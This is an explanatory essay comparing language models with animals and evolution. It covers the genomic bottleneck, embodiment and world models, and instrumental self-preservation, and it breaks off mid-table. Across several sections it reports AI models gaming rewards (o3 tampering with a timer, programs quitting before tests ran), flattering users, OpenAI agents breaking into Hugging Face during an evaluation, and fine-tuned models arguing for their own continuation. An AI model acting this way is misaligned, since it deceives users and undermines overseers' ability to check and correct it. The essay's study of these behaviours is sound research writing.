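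Models seem to learn badly or well depending on whether we compare pretraining to a childhood or to evolution. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, allows at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times as many. That makes the model an extraordinarily slow learner if pretraining corresponds to a childhood, but if it corresponds to evolution, we should compare the child with a model learning a new task from its prompt, which may take only a handful of examples.

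Training doesn't completely match either evolution or a child's learning. Models learn facts in training that no child is born knowing, such as the capital of France, so we can't count all of a model's knowledge as inheritance. A child also takes in sights, sounds and touch, which comparing word counts leaves out.

### How much can a genome carry?

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that AI researchers overestimate the role of learning. One system that answers questions about pictures learned from more than 10 million labelled examples. To get as many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours, which leaves hardly any time for learning. A cleverer way to learn from unlabelled experience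 is therefore unlikely to explain these abilities, even if children have one. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

If so much is innate, the genome has to carry it. Zador calls the limit on how much it can carry the "genomic bottleneck". The table combines figures from *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) and *Lost in translation* with the storage Llama 3 needs at 16 bits per parameter.

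| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Genome of the worm *C. elegans* | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Which of the worm's 302 neurons connect | 9 × 10⁴ |
| Human genome | 10⁹ to 6 × 10⁹ |
| Human synapses, at one bit each | 10¹⁴ |
| Full wiring of the human cortex | at least 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 10¹² |

The worm's genome is large enough to list all its neural connections 2,000 times over, while the human genome is too small to list ours by a factor of between 17,000 and a million. The two human estimates differ partly because the higher one allows more than one bit per connection. Specifying one target among 10 billion cortical neurons takes 33 bits, so at 3,000 connections per neuron the total is about 10¹⁵ bits. On either estimate, the human genome can only contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours".

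Shuvaev and colleagues used two artificial networks to test whether rules that compact could encode a skill. The "brain" had about 600,000 parameters and recognised handwritten digits. The "genome" had about 2,000 parameters and, given the labels of any two neurons in the brain, output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the brain for a few steps, fitted the genome to the brain's connections, rebuilt the brain from the genome and repeated the cycle. After these cycles, a freshly rebuilt brain recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a conventionally trained network and 10% for guessing.

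The small genome passed on a finished skill rather than a better way to learn, which is relevant to the disagreement between Karpathy and Patel. In a second test, with colour photographs, the rebuilt networks started with higher scores but improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same score. A network grown from the digit genome learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. The experiment therefore gives Karpathy some support, but its compression was only 322-fold, far less than a human genome would need, and it used gradient descent in place of evolution.

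The bottleneck may also help to explain why animals and models start out with such different behaviour. A genome can encode hunger, fear and a way of digging burrows, but it is too small to store a library of text. Llama 3's parameters take up nearly 190 times as many bits as the larger estimate for the human genome, and every copy of the model includes all of them. Each copy can therefore start with millions of specific facts and turns of phrase, which no newborn animal could inherit.

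### Flattery

Karpathy's essays contain predictions but no measurements. His prediction that models will flatter their users has the most direct support. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. Across several sets of questions, the models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

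They then ran experiments with 1,604 participants. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on such ratings would be selecting for flattery, which is the pressure Karpathy describes.

OpenAI came close to demonstrating this by accident in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI released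 it. The update also included other changes, so this isn't a clean test of the new reward's effect.

User approval may not be the only cause of flattery. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions after a user stated a view. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and AI research. Smaller models agreed less, and training on human preferences made little difference. These results suggest that imitating text can be enough to produce flattery, and that larger models flatter more. But Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had criticised Cotra's report, later ran a similar test on OpenAI models that had only learned to predict text, and found no flattery at any size. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on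 what a developer trains the model on.

### Chasing the score

A model under pressure to earn rewards should sometimes pursue a high score instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, measured how often this happened. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set, mostly of software tasks. METR thought the gap was mainly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of them, o3 had to make a program faster, and it tampered with the timer so that the program always appeared fast.

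This doesn't look like a misunderstanding. METR described such a case to o3 and asked ten times whether the behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and the answer was no every time.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, also from 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker describes how the habit developed during training. A model earned rewards when its programs passed a set of tests. It learned to make a program quit before the tests ran, which the system counted as a pass, and the trick spread across the training tasks until the researchers closed the loophole. The same tendency may explain a much larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to find out how the scoring worked.

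Evolution produces comparable mistakes. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps, like an enormous female. As long as only females had those features, males that pursued them left more offspring. The beetle and o3 both do what led to success in the past. But a biologist can work out the beetle's cue from how it lives, whereas we need to know how OpenAI scored o3 to predict what it will pursue.

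### Uneven ability

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two months later, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test of whether models can tell the time. He drew 180 analogue clocks himself, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and showed them to 11 leading models. People read 89% of the clocks correctly, while the best model read 13%. When a model read the time correctly, it could nearly always answer follow-up questions, such as what the clock would show three hours later, so the difficulty was in reading the clock rather than in the arithmetic.

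Weaknesses like this can shrink quickly once developers know about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best model's score for reading analogue clocks at 50.1%, a large improvement but still far below human performance.

Karpathy attributes the unevenness to the details of the training data and tasks. A team led by Tom McCoy tested a similar idea in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is identical. GPT-4 had learned by predicting probable text, and this affected its accuracy even on a task where probability should make no difference. Karpathy described a similar problem in the interview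 that Willison excerpts, saying that coding agents kept misreading an unusual program he was writing because they had learned how people typically write such code.

He is less convincing when he argues that evolution makes animals more general because an animal that fails at any task dies. Predators survive even though most of the prey they chase escapes, and natural selection favours only abilities that helped an animal's ancestors. A male jewel beetle can fly, find food and avoid birds, but it mistakes bottles for females. Animals may seem more evenly capable than models partly because we usually watch them doing what they evolved to do, whereas we test models on all kinds of tasks.

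### The case for the squirrel

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award for it, thinks AI researchers should pay more attention to what human minds have in common with animal minds. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he said that if we understood a squirrel, "we'd be almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He regards language as a thin layer on top of what we share with animals. Karpathy responded to the interview in *Animals vs Ghosts*.

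Sutton bases his argument on how animals learn. A squirrel tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. Nobody shows it the correct movement, whereas pretraining compares a language model's prediction with the correct token each time and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Sutton also holds that intelligence requires a goal. An animal can find out that it was wrong, because the branch breaks or the nut isn't there. A language model learns to predict what a person would say next, and its parameters don't change when a user's reply is unexpected.

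Patel objected that people learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills such as Arctic seal hunting pass from one generation to the next. The hunt has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. Patel also pointed out that models trained to solve mathematics problems seem to have a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is calculation, whereas an agent in the physical world has to act to discover the consequences of its actions.

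Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn from labelled answers and that models lack something important. He disagrees mainly about the squirrel, because like the zebra it starts with a brain that evolution has prepared, so it isn't an example of an algorithm that learns everything from experience. AlphaZero did learn Go from nothing, but Go is a closed world with a few simple rules.

Zador's work strengthens this objection. He too recommends a rodent as the target, arguing that the step from a mouse to a person is probably smaller than the step from current AI to a mouse. But he thinks most of a mouse's abilities come from inherited wiring. If he is right, someone who fully understood how squirrels learn would still have to find out what evolution built into them.

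AI also doesn't seem to have to reach the animal stage first, since language models learned to write software before robots could do Moravec's chores. Sutton could reply that these models will stall when they run out of human knowledge to absorb. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. He argues that agents have to keep adjusting because the world is vastly more complicated than any mind or simulation, so whatever they learned in advance will be wrong somewhere.

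Even Sutton doesn't want to follow animals all the way. Like Moravec, he expects people to copy what one robot has learned to others.

An agent that learned like a squirrel wouldn't necessarily behave like one. If Karpathy is right, its behaviour would depend mostly on what its developers rewarded. If they rewarded it for pleasing users, it might learn to flatter them, and continual learning might make this worse by letting it discover what kind of flattery works on each person.

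Karpathy says the gap between models and animals may not be permanent. He told Patel that developers can and should make models more animal-like, and in *Animals vs Ghosts* he suggests borrowing curiosity, play, competition among many agents and culture. He thinks it equally possible that models will become as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds. It is therefore risky to treat his lists as a fixed description of language models. The behaviour to expect changes as developers change what they reward, so outsiders who want to predict how a new model will act need details of its training that companies rarely publish.

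## What does a model without a body lack?

Sutton's squirrel finds out that it has misjudged a branch when the branch breaks. A language model has no body and therefore no experience of this kind, and several prominent researchers think this limits what it can do. Their objection combines three claims:

- A body supplies data that text doesn't contain. LeCun is the best-known defender of this claim.
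- Acting on the world teaches cause and effect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that intelligence has to grow out of physical interaction with the world.
- Thought itself depends on a body. Theorists of embodied cognition, a school of thought in psychology and philosophy, hold this view.

Each claim implies a different remedy. If a model only lacks data, a camera could supply it. If it has to learn by acting, it needs something to act on, though a simulated world might be enough. If thought itself depends on a body, neither a camera nor a simulated world would help.

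### What a cat predicts and what a child sees

LeCun thinks a cat has a "world model" and a language model doesn't. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A cat looking up at a shelf can predict where a jump would take it and look for another route if the jump would fall short. LeCun told his audience that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their own actions, and that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

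He blames the training data. In March 2024 he compared the text that a large language model learns from with what a four-year-old has seen. These are his own figures, from Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*:

| | Text | Four-year-old's vision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10¹³ tokens | 16,000 waking hours |
| Data rate | 2 bytes per token | 20 megabytes per second |
| Total | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁵ bytes |

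The child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the text contains, even though reading the text would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day.

The ratio of 50 is not very reliable. In The Next Web's account of LeCun's July 2026 talk, the text and the child's visual input both come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which makes the ratio about 1. The child's total would be that low only if the optic nerve carried less than 2 megabytes per second instead of 20.

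Fridman objected that language is already compressed. He argued that one sentence about glasses breaking when people drop them can replace hours of watching, whereas two successive glimpses of a kitchen are almost identical. LeCun answered that language is only a rough description of what we perceive, and that someone building a table works from a mental picture that has little to do with words. By 2026 LeCun granted that video is repetitive but argued that it is still full of information about how the world works.

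Children born blind are harder for him to explain. They miss nearly all of the 10¹⁵ bytes, yet they learn that objects fall and that a cup holds water, presumably through touch, sound and handling things. The number of bytes reaching the eye therefore can't be what matters most.

Many developers already add video to the training data, but LeCun thinks the method that works for text fails for video. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't reveal the texture of the carpet about to appear. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network converts both a complete scene and a damaged copy of it into abstract summaries, and another learns to predict the complete scene's summary from the copy's.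 The summaries can leave out details that are impossible to predict, such as the carpet's texture.

LeCun says that his company's video models can already detect when something physically impossible happens in a video. If so, a system without a body can acquire some physical common sense from video alone. That seems compatible with what he told Fridman, which was that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be a simulation.

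### Learning by acting

Watching can leave a learner unsure what causes what. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun distinguishes a model that predicts what will happen next from a causal model, which predicts what would happen after an intervention. His example of the second is a baby in a highchair who throws one toy after another on the floor and watches each one drop. Some babies do this at around eight months, and LeCun regards it as an experiment. Most babies haven't worked out at six months that all unsupported objects fall, but they have by ten months.

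*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a machine in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to switch between them.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. He was arguing against programs that reasoned with symbols their programmers had typed in, such as "box" and "banana", with no connection to real boxes or bananas. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", so a robot that can look again has little need to store a description of its surroundings.

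Brooks's group built robots to test this. The smallest, Squirt, weighed about 50 grams and ran on 1,300 bytes of code. It moved in a spiral until it found a dark place, then stopped. If it heard a sharp noise and then a few minutes of silence, it headed towards where the noise had come from and looked for a new place to hide. Squirt behaves like a cautious insect, though nothing in its code represents a room or a source of danger. It is evidence of how little a system needs to store if it keeps sensing. However, it is not evidence of how much a system learns by acting, because its programmers wrote these behaviours.

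Brooks also argued from the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Evolution took much longer to produce animals that could move around and stay alive than to get from there to reasoning, so he thought reasoning must be "rather simple" by comparison.

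The time evolution took to produce an ability is weak evidence of how hard that ability is to build. By the same dates, nearly three billion years passed before the first vertebrates appeared, so most of the time went into developing cells. That doesn't imply that building a cell is the main obstacle to AI. An ability can also appear late because earlier animals had no use for it.

LeCun similarly wrote in a 2023 post, reprinted by Language Log, that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before that of people. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) summarises his view that the hardest step in AI is getting to the level of a dog.

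There are two reasons to doubt that learning cause and effect requires a body. First, astronomers learned to predict how planets move without being able to push one and see what happens. LeCun gives this example himself and accepts that astronomers' models are "kind of causal". Second, text contains the results of many other people's experiments, including what happens when someone tampers with a barometer.

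The other reason is that software can act too. A coding agent can intervene by changing a line, then run the program to see whether the error has gone. Reinforcement learning can reward it for fixing the error. The objection is therefore stronger against a model that has only learned to predict text than against the agents developers now train.

### Why housework is harder than chess

Two years before Brooks's paper, Moravec had described what is now called Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and the reverse. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his observation that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. LeCun gives newer examples. A language model can pass the bar exam, he notes, but machines can't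 learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or load a dishwasher at the first attempt, as a 10-year-old can.

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. The parts of the brain that control sensing and movement contain, in his words, "a billion years of experience" of how to survive. Conscious reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top, and it works only because the older parts support it. We are so good at seeing and walking that we don't notice how difficult they are.

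This account convincingly explains why walking feels easy to us. It explains less well why walking is hard for machines, because a machine doesn't have to acquire abilities in the order that evolution did. Sight is hundreds of millions of years old, but recognising objects in photographs was one of the first things neural networks did well in the 2010s. By then researchers had millions of labelled photographs to train them on. Nobody has collected a comparable record of the forces in a hand drying a wine glass. The amount of available training data seems to predict how hard a skill is for machines better than the skill's evolutionary age does.

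### Does thought itself need a body?

Mitchell counts the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies that make people too optimistic about AI. One of her examples is Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain, which she criticizes for treating the body as unnecessary.

Mitchell cites two main kinds of evidence that human thought depends on the body. Neuroscientists have found that the brain circuits for thinking have many links to those for sensing and moving, and that abstract thinking uses the brain's maps of the body. Linguists point to the physical metaphors in everyday speech, such as grasping an idea or feeling down. Mitchell concludes that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, and may be inseparable from them. She therefore doubts warnings by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell about a superintelligent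 machine that pursues an absurd goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible.

All this evidence comes from people. It may show how human thought works, but it doesn't show that all thought must work that way. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), a collection of neuroscientists' opinions, Jianhua Cang points out that aeroplanes cross oceans without flying as birds do.

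A defender of embodied cognition can reply that language models depend on bodies indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text. Juan Alvaro Gallego says in the same collection that models excel at problems people can put into words because "they were literally trained on us". This is a good reply, but it gives up the strongest form of the claim, because it implies that a system can reason without a body of its own as long as others have described what they learned with theirs. Gallego is undecided. Part of him thinks human-like intelligence needs a body, but he also suggests that goals and a digital world to interact with might be enough.

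### Children and models in the same arena

Most tests of physical common sense use written questions or pictures. In one, people and models chose between a rubbish bag and a tin can as material for an outdoor pillow. In another, models judged from pictures whether a tower of blocks was stable, and only GPT-4V did better than guessing. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could also act on such knowledge.

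They used Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena with tasks based on animal experiments. The player controls a ball and collects green and yellow balls while avoiding red ones. The arena can contain ramps, tunnels and transparent walls. The transparent walls pose much the same problem as the tube in MacLean's test of self-control. The easiest level only requires the player to reach food. Level 8 tests whether the player remembers objects that have gone out of sight, and level 10 tests whether it can use tools.

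The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three attempts at each of 40 tasks, four from each of the ten levels. In an earlier study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 had played the same tasks. A model received a picture of the arena, wrote commands to turn by some angle or go forward some distance, and then received the next picture.

The models completed some tasks at the two easiest levels and very few at the harder ones. The children did better at every level, although at four levels their typical range of scores overlapped with the models'. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no consistent difference.

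The arrangement put the models at a disadvantage. They saw nothing while a command was running, so a model that turned all the way around could miss a reward it had passed halfway through the turn. They often steered just to one side of a target. They could give only 30 sets of commands per task, and they started each task afresh, while the children could improve over all 40 tasks. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have been harder to steer through than to understand. The models also date from mid-2024, so their scores are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

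A comparison with other programs gives a further reason not to blame the lack of a body. The language models never beat the ten best entrants in a 2019 competition held in the same arena. Like GPT-4o, those entrants were programs without bodies, but their developers had trained them in the arena, though not on these particular tasks. If practice in a simulation is enough to close this gap, a language model's problem is that it has had little practice at moving around.

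### Robots in the home

LeCun's best evidence came in July 2026, when he pointed out that there were still no domestic robots and no Level 5 self-driving cars, which can drive without help anywhere a person could. By domestic robots he evidently means robots that do housework in general, not robot vacuum cleaners.

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one, a 1X employee controlled it remotely, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

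That demonstration is discouraging for household robots, but it also complicates LeCun's argument. The person steering the robot had a human brain and a lifetime's experience of handling dishes, and the robot was still slow, so part of the problem must be its hands, motors and sense of touch. Better software could not fix all of that, even if it contained a world model.

Cars offer a clearer comparison, because a person can drive the same car well. Waymo's taxis already carry passengers without a driver, though only in certain areas. Their software needed many millions of miles of driving to learn this, while LeCun's 17-year-old needs 20 hours. A teenager starts with years of experience moving through the world, and a machine without this experience can apparently still learn to drive but needs far more practice.

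### What models have done without a body

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Correcting faulty problems may explain some of the rise, but not most of it.

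In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that language models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan". That claim is hard to maintain about a system that solves research-level mathematics problems. He has since narrowed it, telling Manyika that systems which generate many possible answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He may be right about the term, but these systems have no bodies either, and if they don't count as language models, none of their successes could count against his claim about language models.

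Mathematics may be the easiest subject for a system without a body, because its conclusions follow from written definitions. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, is more relevant to the claim about learning by acting. It puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and seeing what changes. People can solve all the environments.

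The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The foundation measured the 62.7% score with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so that score is suitable for comparing models from different companies.

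On the same day, the same Astra model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Much of its difficulty on the standard harness therefore probably came from keeping track of what it had already seen and tried, which has little to do with lacking a body.

So at least one model can discover what its actions do in an unfamiliar setting, which is close to what LeCun said in April almost no agent could do. But these settings are much simpler than a kitchen, because they have exact rules and no wet, soft or slippery objects.

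### Where to expect failure

A model without a body is likely to fail at tasks that depend on knowledge nobody writes down. There are plenty of instructions for washing a glass, but few include how hard to grip it, because readers can judge that by touch. Failure is more likely still if the system has to react in a fraction of a second, or if its mistakes would do too much harm for it to practise millions of times. Housework, nursing and most repair work have all of these features.

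Simulation can provide some of the missing practice. A robot can practise walking in a simulator because engineers can simulate rigid legs on hard ground fairly well, but cloth, food and liquids are much harder to simulate accurately. If missing practice is the main problem, robots should learn to climb stairs long before they can make a bed. If they still can't do either after plenty of practice in good simulators, the case for LeCun's view that they lack a world model will be stronger.

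The lack of a body does not rule out advanced reasoning, planning or learning from the results of one's actions, though people have thought it does. In mathematics and programming, most of what a learner needs is already in writing, and a computer can often check the answer. Mitchell repeats a joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus that treating every success in AI as a step towards general intelligence is like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Failures call for the same caution, because a robot's trouble with a dishwasher is very little evidence of how well the same company's models can prove theorems.

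It also tells us little about how dangerous those models are. LeCun wanted to see a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 lacked a cat's physical skills, but they only needed to use computers.

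## Will a system that cannot die try to preserve itself?

A cat's body gives it physical skills, but also something to lose, because a cat that stops eating or misjudges a jump can die. A language model has no life to lose, but it might still have a reason to resist shutdown. That depends on what mortality is, and on whether anything other than a fear of death could lead a system to protect itself.

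### Two kinds of mortality

To stay alive, an animal must keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, and it shivers, drinks or eats to do so. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio of the University of Southern California argue that an intelligent machine should have something similar. They think an agent in an unpredictable world needs to put self-preservation above its other goals. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they regard feelings as signals that something needs repair. A robot with such feelings would have to sense its own internal state, and Man and Damasio hope that soft, flexible materials could provide a suitable body.

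They make this proposal because today's machines lack homeostasis. Cooling systems and data-centre staff keep a language model's chips running, and the model normally receives no information about the chips.

An animal's knowledge also dies with it. A bee stores what it has learned about the local flowers in the strengths of its synapses, which would be useless in any other brain. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this "mortal computation". People can copy a model's parameters to other chips, as Moravec expected them to do with a robot's learning. Hinton thought that giving up the ability to copy might sometimes be worthwhile, because hardware that doesn't have to behave exactly like other hardware could use far less energy.

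A system can be mortal in one of these ways but not the other. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low regulates its own state, but its maker can copy its software. A chip of the kind Hinton described might contain knowledge that nobody can copy, yet have no need to regulate its own state. Current language models are not mortal in either way.

### What would count as death?

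At least three events in the life of a model resemble death:

- A conversation ends. The working data for that conversation may disappear, but the parameters stay as they were.
- The developer deletes the parameters. This is final only if no copy remains anywhere.
- A successor replaces the model. The developer stops running the old one but may keep its parameters in storage, so it could run again.

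When an animal dies, its experience and its knowledge are lost together. For a model, one can be lost without the other, so we need to know which loss a system is supposed to avoid. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that software can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, so it may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. He suggests that a key part of survival for such software is that its goals continue.

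Suppose a coding agent's only goal is to repair a program. If another copy can finish the repair, the agent loses nothing when someone stops it. But if the developer retrains it to pursue a different goal, it loses the original one even though every machine keeps running.

### No evolution, no survival instinct?

Zador and LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that AI systems have no reason to seek power or preserve themselves. Natural selection favoured intelligence in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce. It also built the goal of survival into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so "they did not need to evolve a survival instinct", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Karpathy also lists self-preservation as a result of the pressures that shape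 animals, not those that shape models.

Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal to fight but don't give it the urge to. They also note that female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals, live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

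The elephants are reasonable evidence about dominance but not about self-preservation. A female elephant that never competes for rank still flees from danger. Every animal in the comparison evolved an instinct to preserve itself, so none of them can show what an intelligent system without that instinct would do.

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't bring an animal's fear of death with it, so anyone who expects a model to try to preserve itself has to explain where that tendency would come from. It could come from training, which gave language models the ability to write sonnets without natural selection. And if intelligence can serve any goal, staying on may make some of those goals easier to reach.

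### Goals that require staying on

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in a talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

1. The robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess.
3. By its own standard, then, letting someone turn it off is a very bad choice, and it acts to prevent this.

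The robot does not need fear, a body or ancestors to try to preserve itself. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument and could explain it to his friends.

Bostrom puts it more generally. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often help achieve it if the agent is still around to act, so it has a reason to continue existing even if it places no value on its own survival. Self-preservation is then an instrumental goal, which means the agent pursues it only because it helps with something else. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an inner urge. He compares them to filing a tax return. Most people have no drive to file one, but they do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want.

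An instrumental reason to survive should disappear when survival stops being useful, whereas an animal's fear persists. The robot should step aside for a better chess robot if its goal is that good chess gets played, but not if its goal is to play the games itself. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between these goals while the robot was playing, but a developer who wants a machine to accept replacement has to care about it.

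In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time. Similarly, if a robot's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, protecting itself may only delay the milk.

Gallow also tests the claim that survival is useful for nearly any goal. He assumes that we know nothing about what a system desires, so we treat its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Let D(W) be how strongly it desires a possible outcome W, and let P_A(W) be the probability of W if it takes action A. A rational system chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

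EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Now let A be preventing shutdown and B be allowing it. The system prefers to prevent shutdown if this difference is positive:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ D(W) × [P_A(W) − P_B(W)]

For every set of desires that would make the system prefer to stay on, there is another set, with the likes and dislikes reversed, that would make it prefer shutdown just as strongly. If the desires are drawn at random, the two sets are equally probable, so the system is as likely to prefer shutdown as to prefer staying on.

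Gallow does find some biases when a system has more options or makes a series of decisions. A system with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that preserve its current desires, or that give it more choices later. The bias towards having more choices later could favour staying on, because a system that is off has no choices to make. But the bias against chance could favour shutdown because, as Gallow notes, keeping a new and disruptive system running may make the future less predictable.

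This is a good answer to the claim that almost any possible mind would protect itself. It is less reassuring about the systems companies build, because developers train agents to finish tasks rather than giving them random goals, and shutdown prevents an agent from finishing. Gallow accepts that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it, but he sets the point aside. Developers can also reward an agent for stopping when asked, and if that training works, stopping becomes part of the agent's goal.

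### Learning about death from people

A model might also imitate the self-preservation in human writing, which includes stories about machines that try to survive. Zador and LeCun mention HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on the crew to save itself. A model that has learned to continue such stories could act like HAL when a user threatens to switch it off, even if shutdown would not interfere with any goal it has.

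Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a digital mind made directly from a human template might inherit the human's motives, though copying could also corrupt them. He was thinking of a detailed emulation of a particular brain. A language model has a much looser connection with people, since it learns from their writing and not from how their brains work.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested whether training text can produce this behaviour. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers. In one version of the training text, the answer to "Are you alive?" is that the model isn't biologically alive but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 scenarios. In each, a second AI model talked with the trained model for up to eight turns, and a third rated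 the result from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

The models trained on answers like this one scored highest. One conversation received 8 out of 10 because the model clearly argued for its own continuation, although it neither refused an instruction nor deceived anyone. Each training example was a single question and answer, so the behaviour had spread to longer conversations. The result shows that text can be enough to produce self-preserving behaviour, but because the researchers chose the text for that purpose, it doesn't show how much of this behaviour ordinary training text produces.

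### How to tell the explanations apart

All three arguments have consequences that experiments can check:

| Argument | When self-preservation should appear | What should weaken it |
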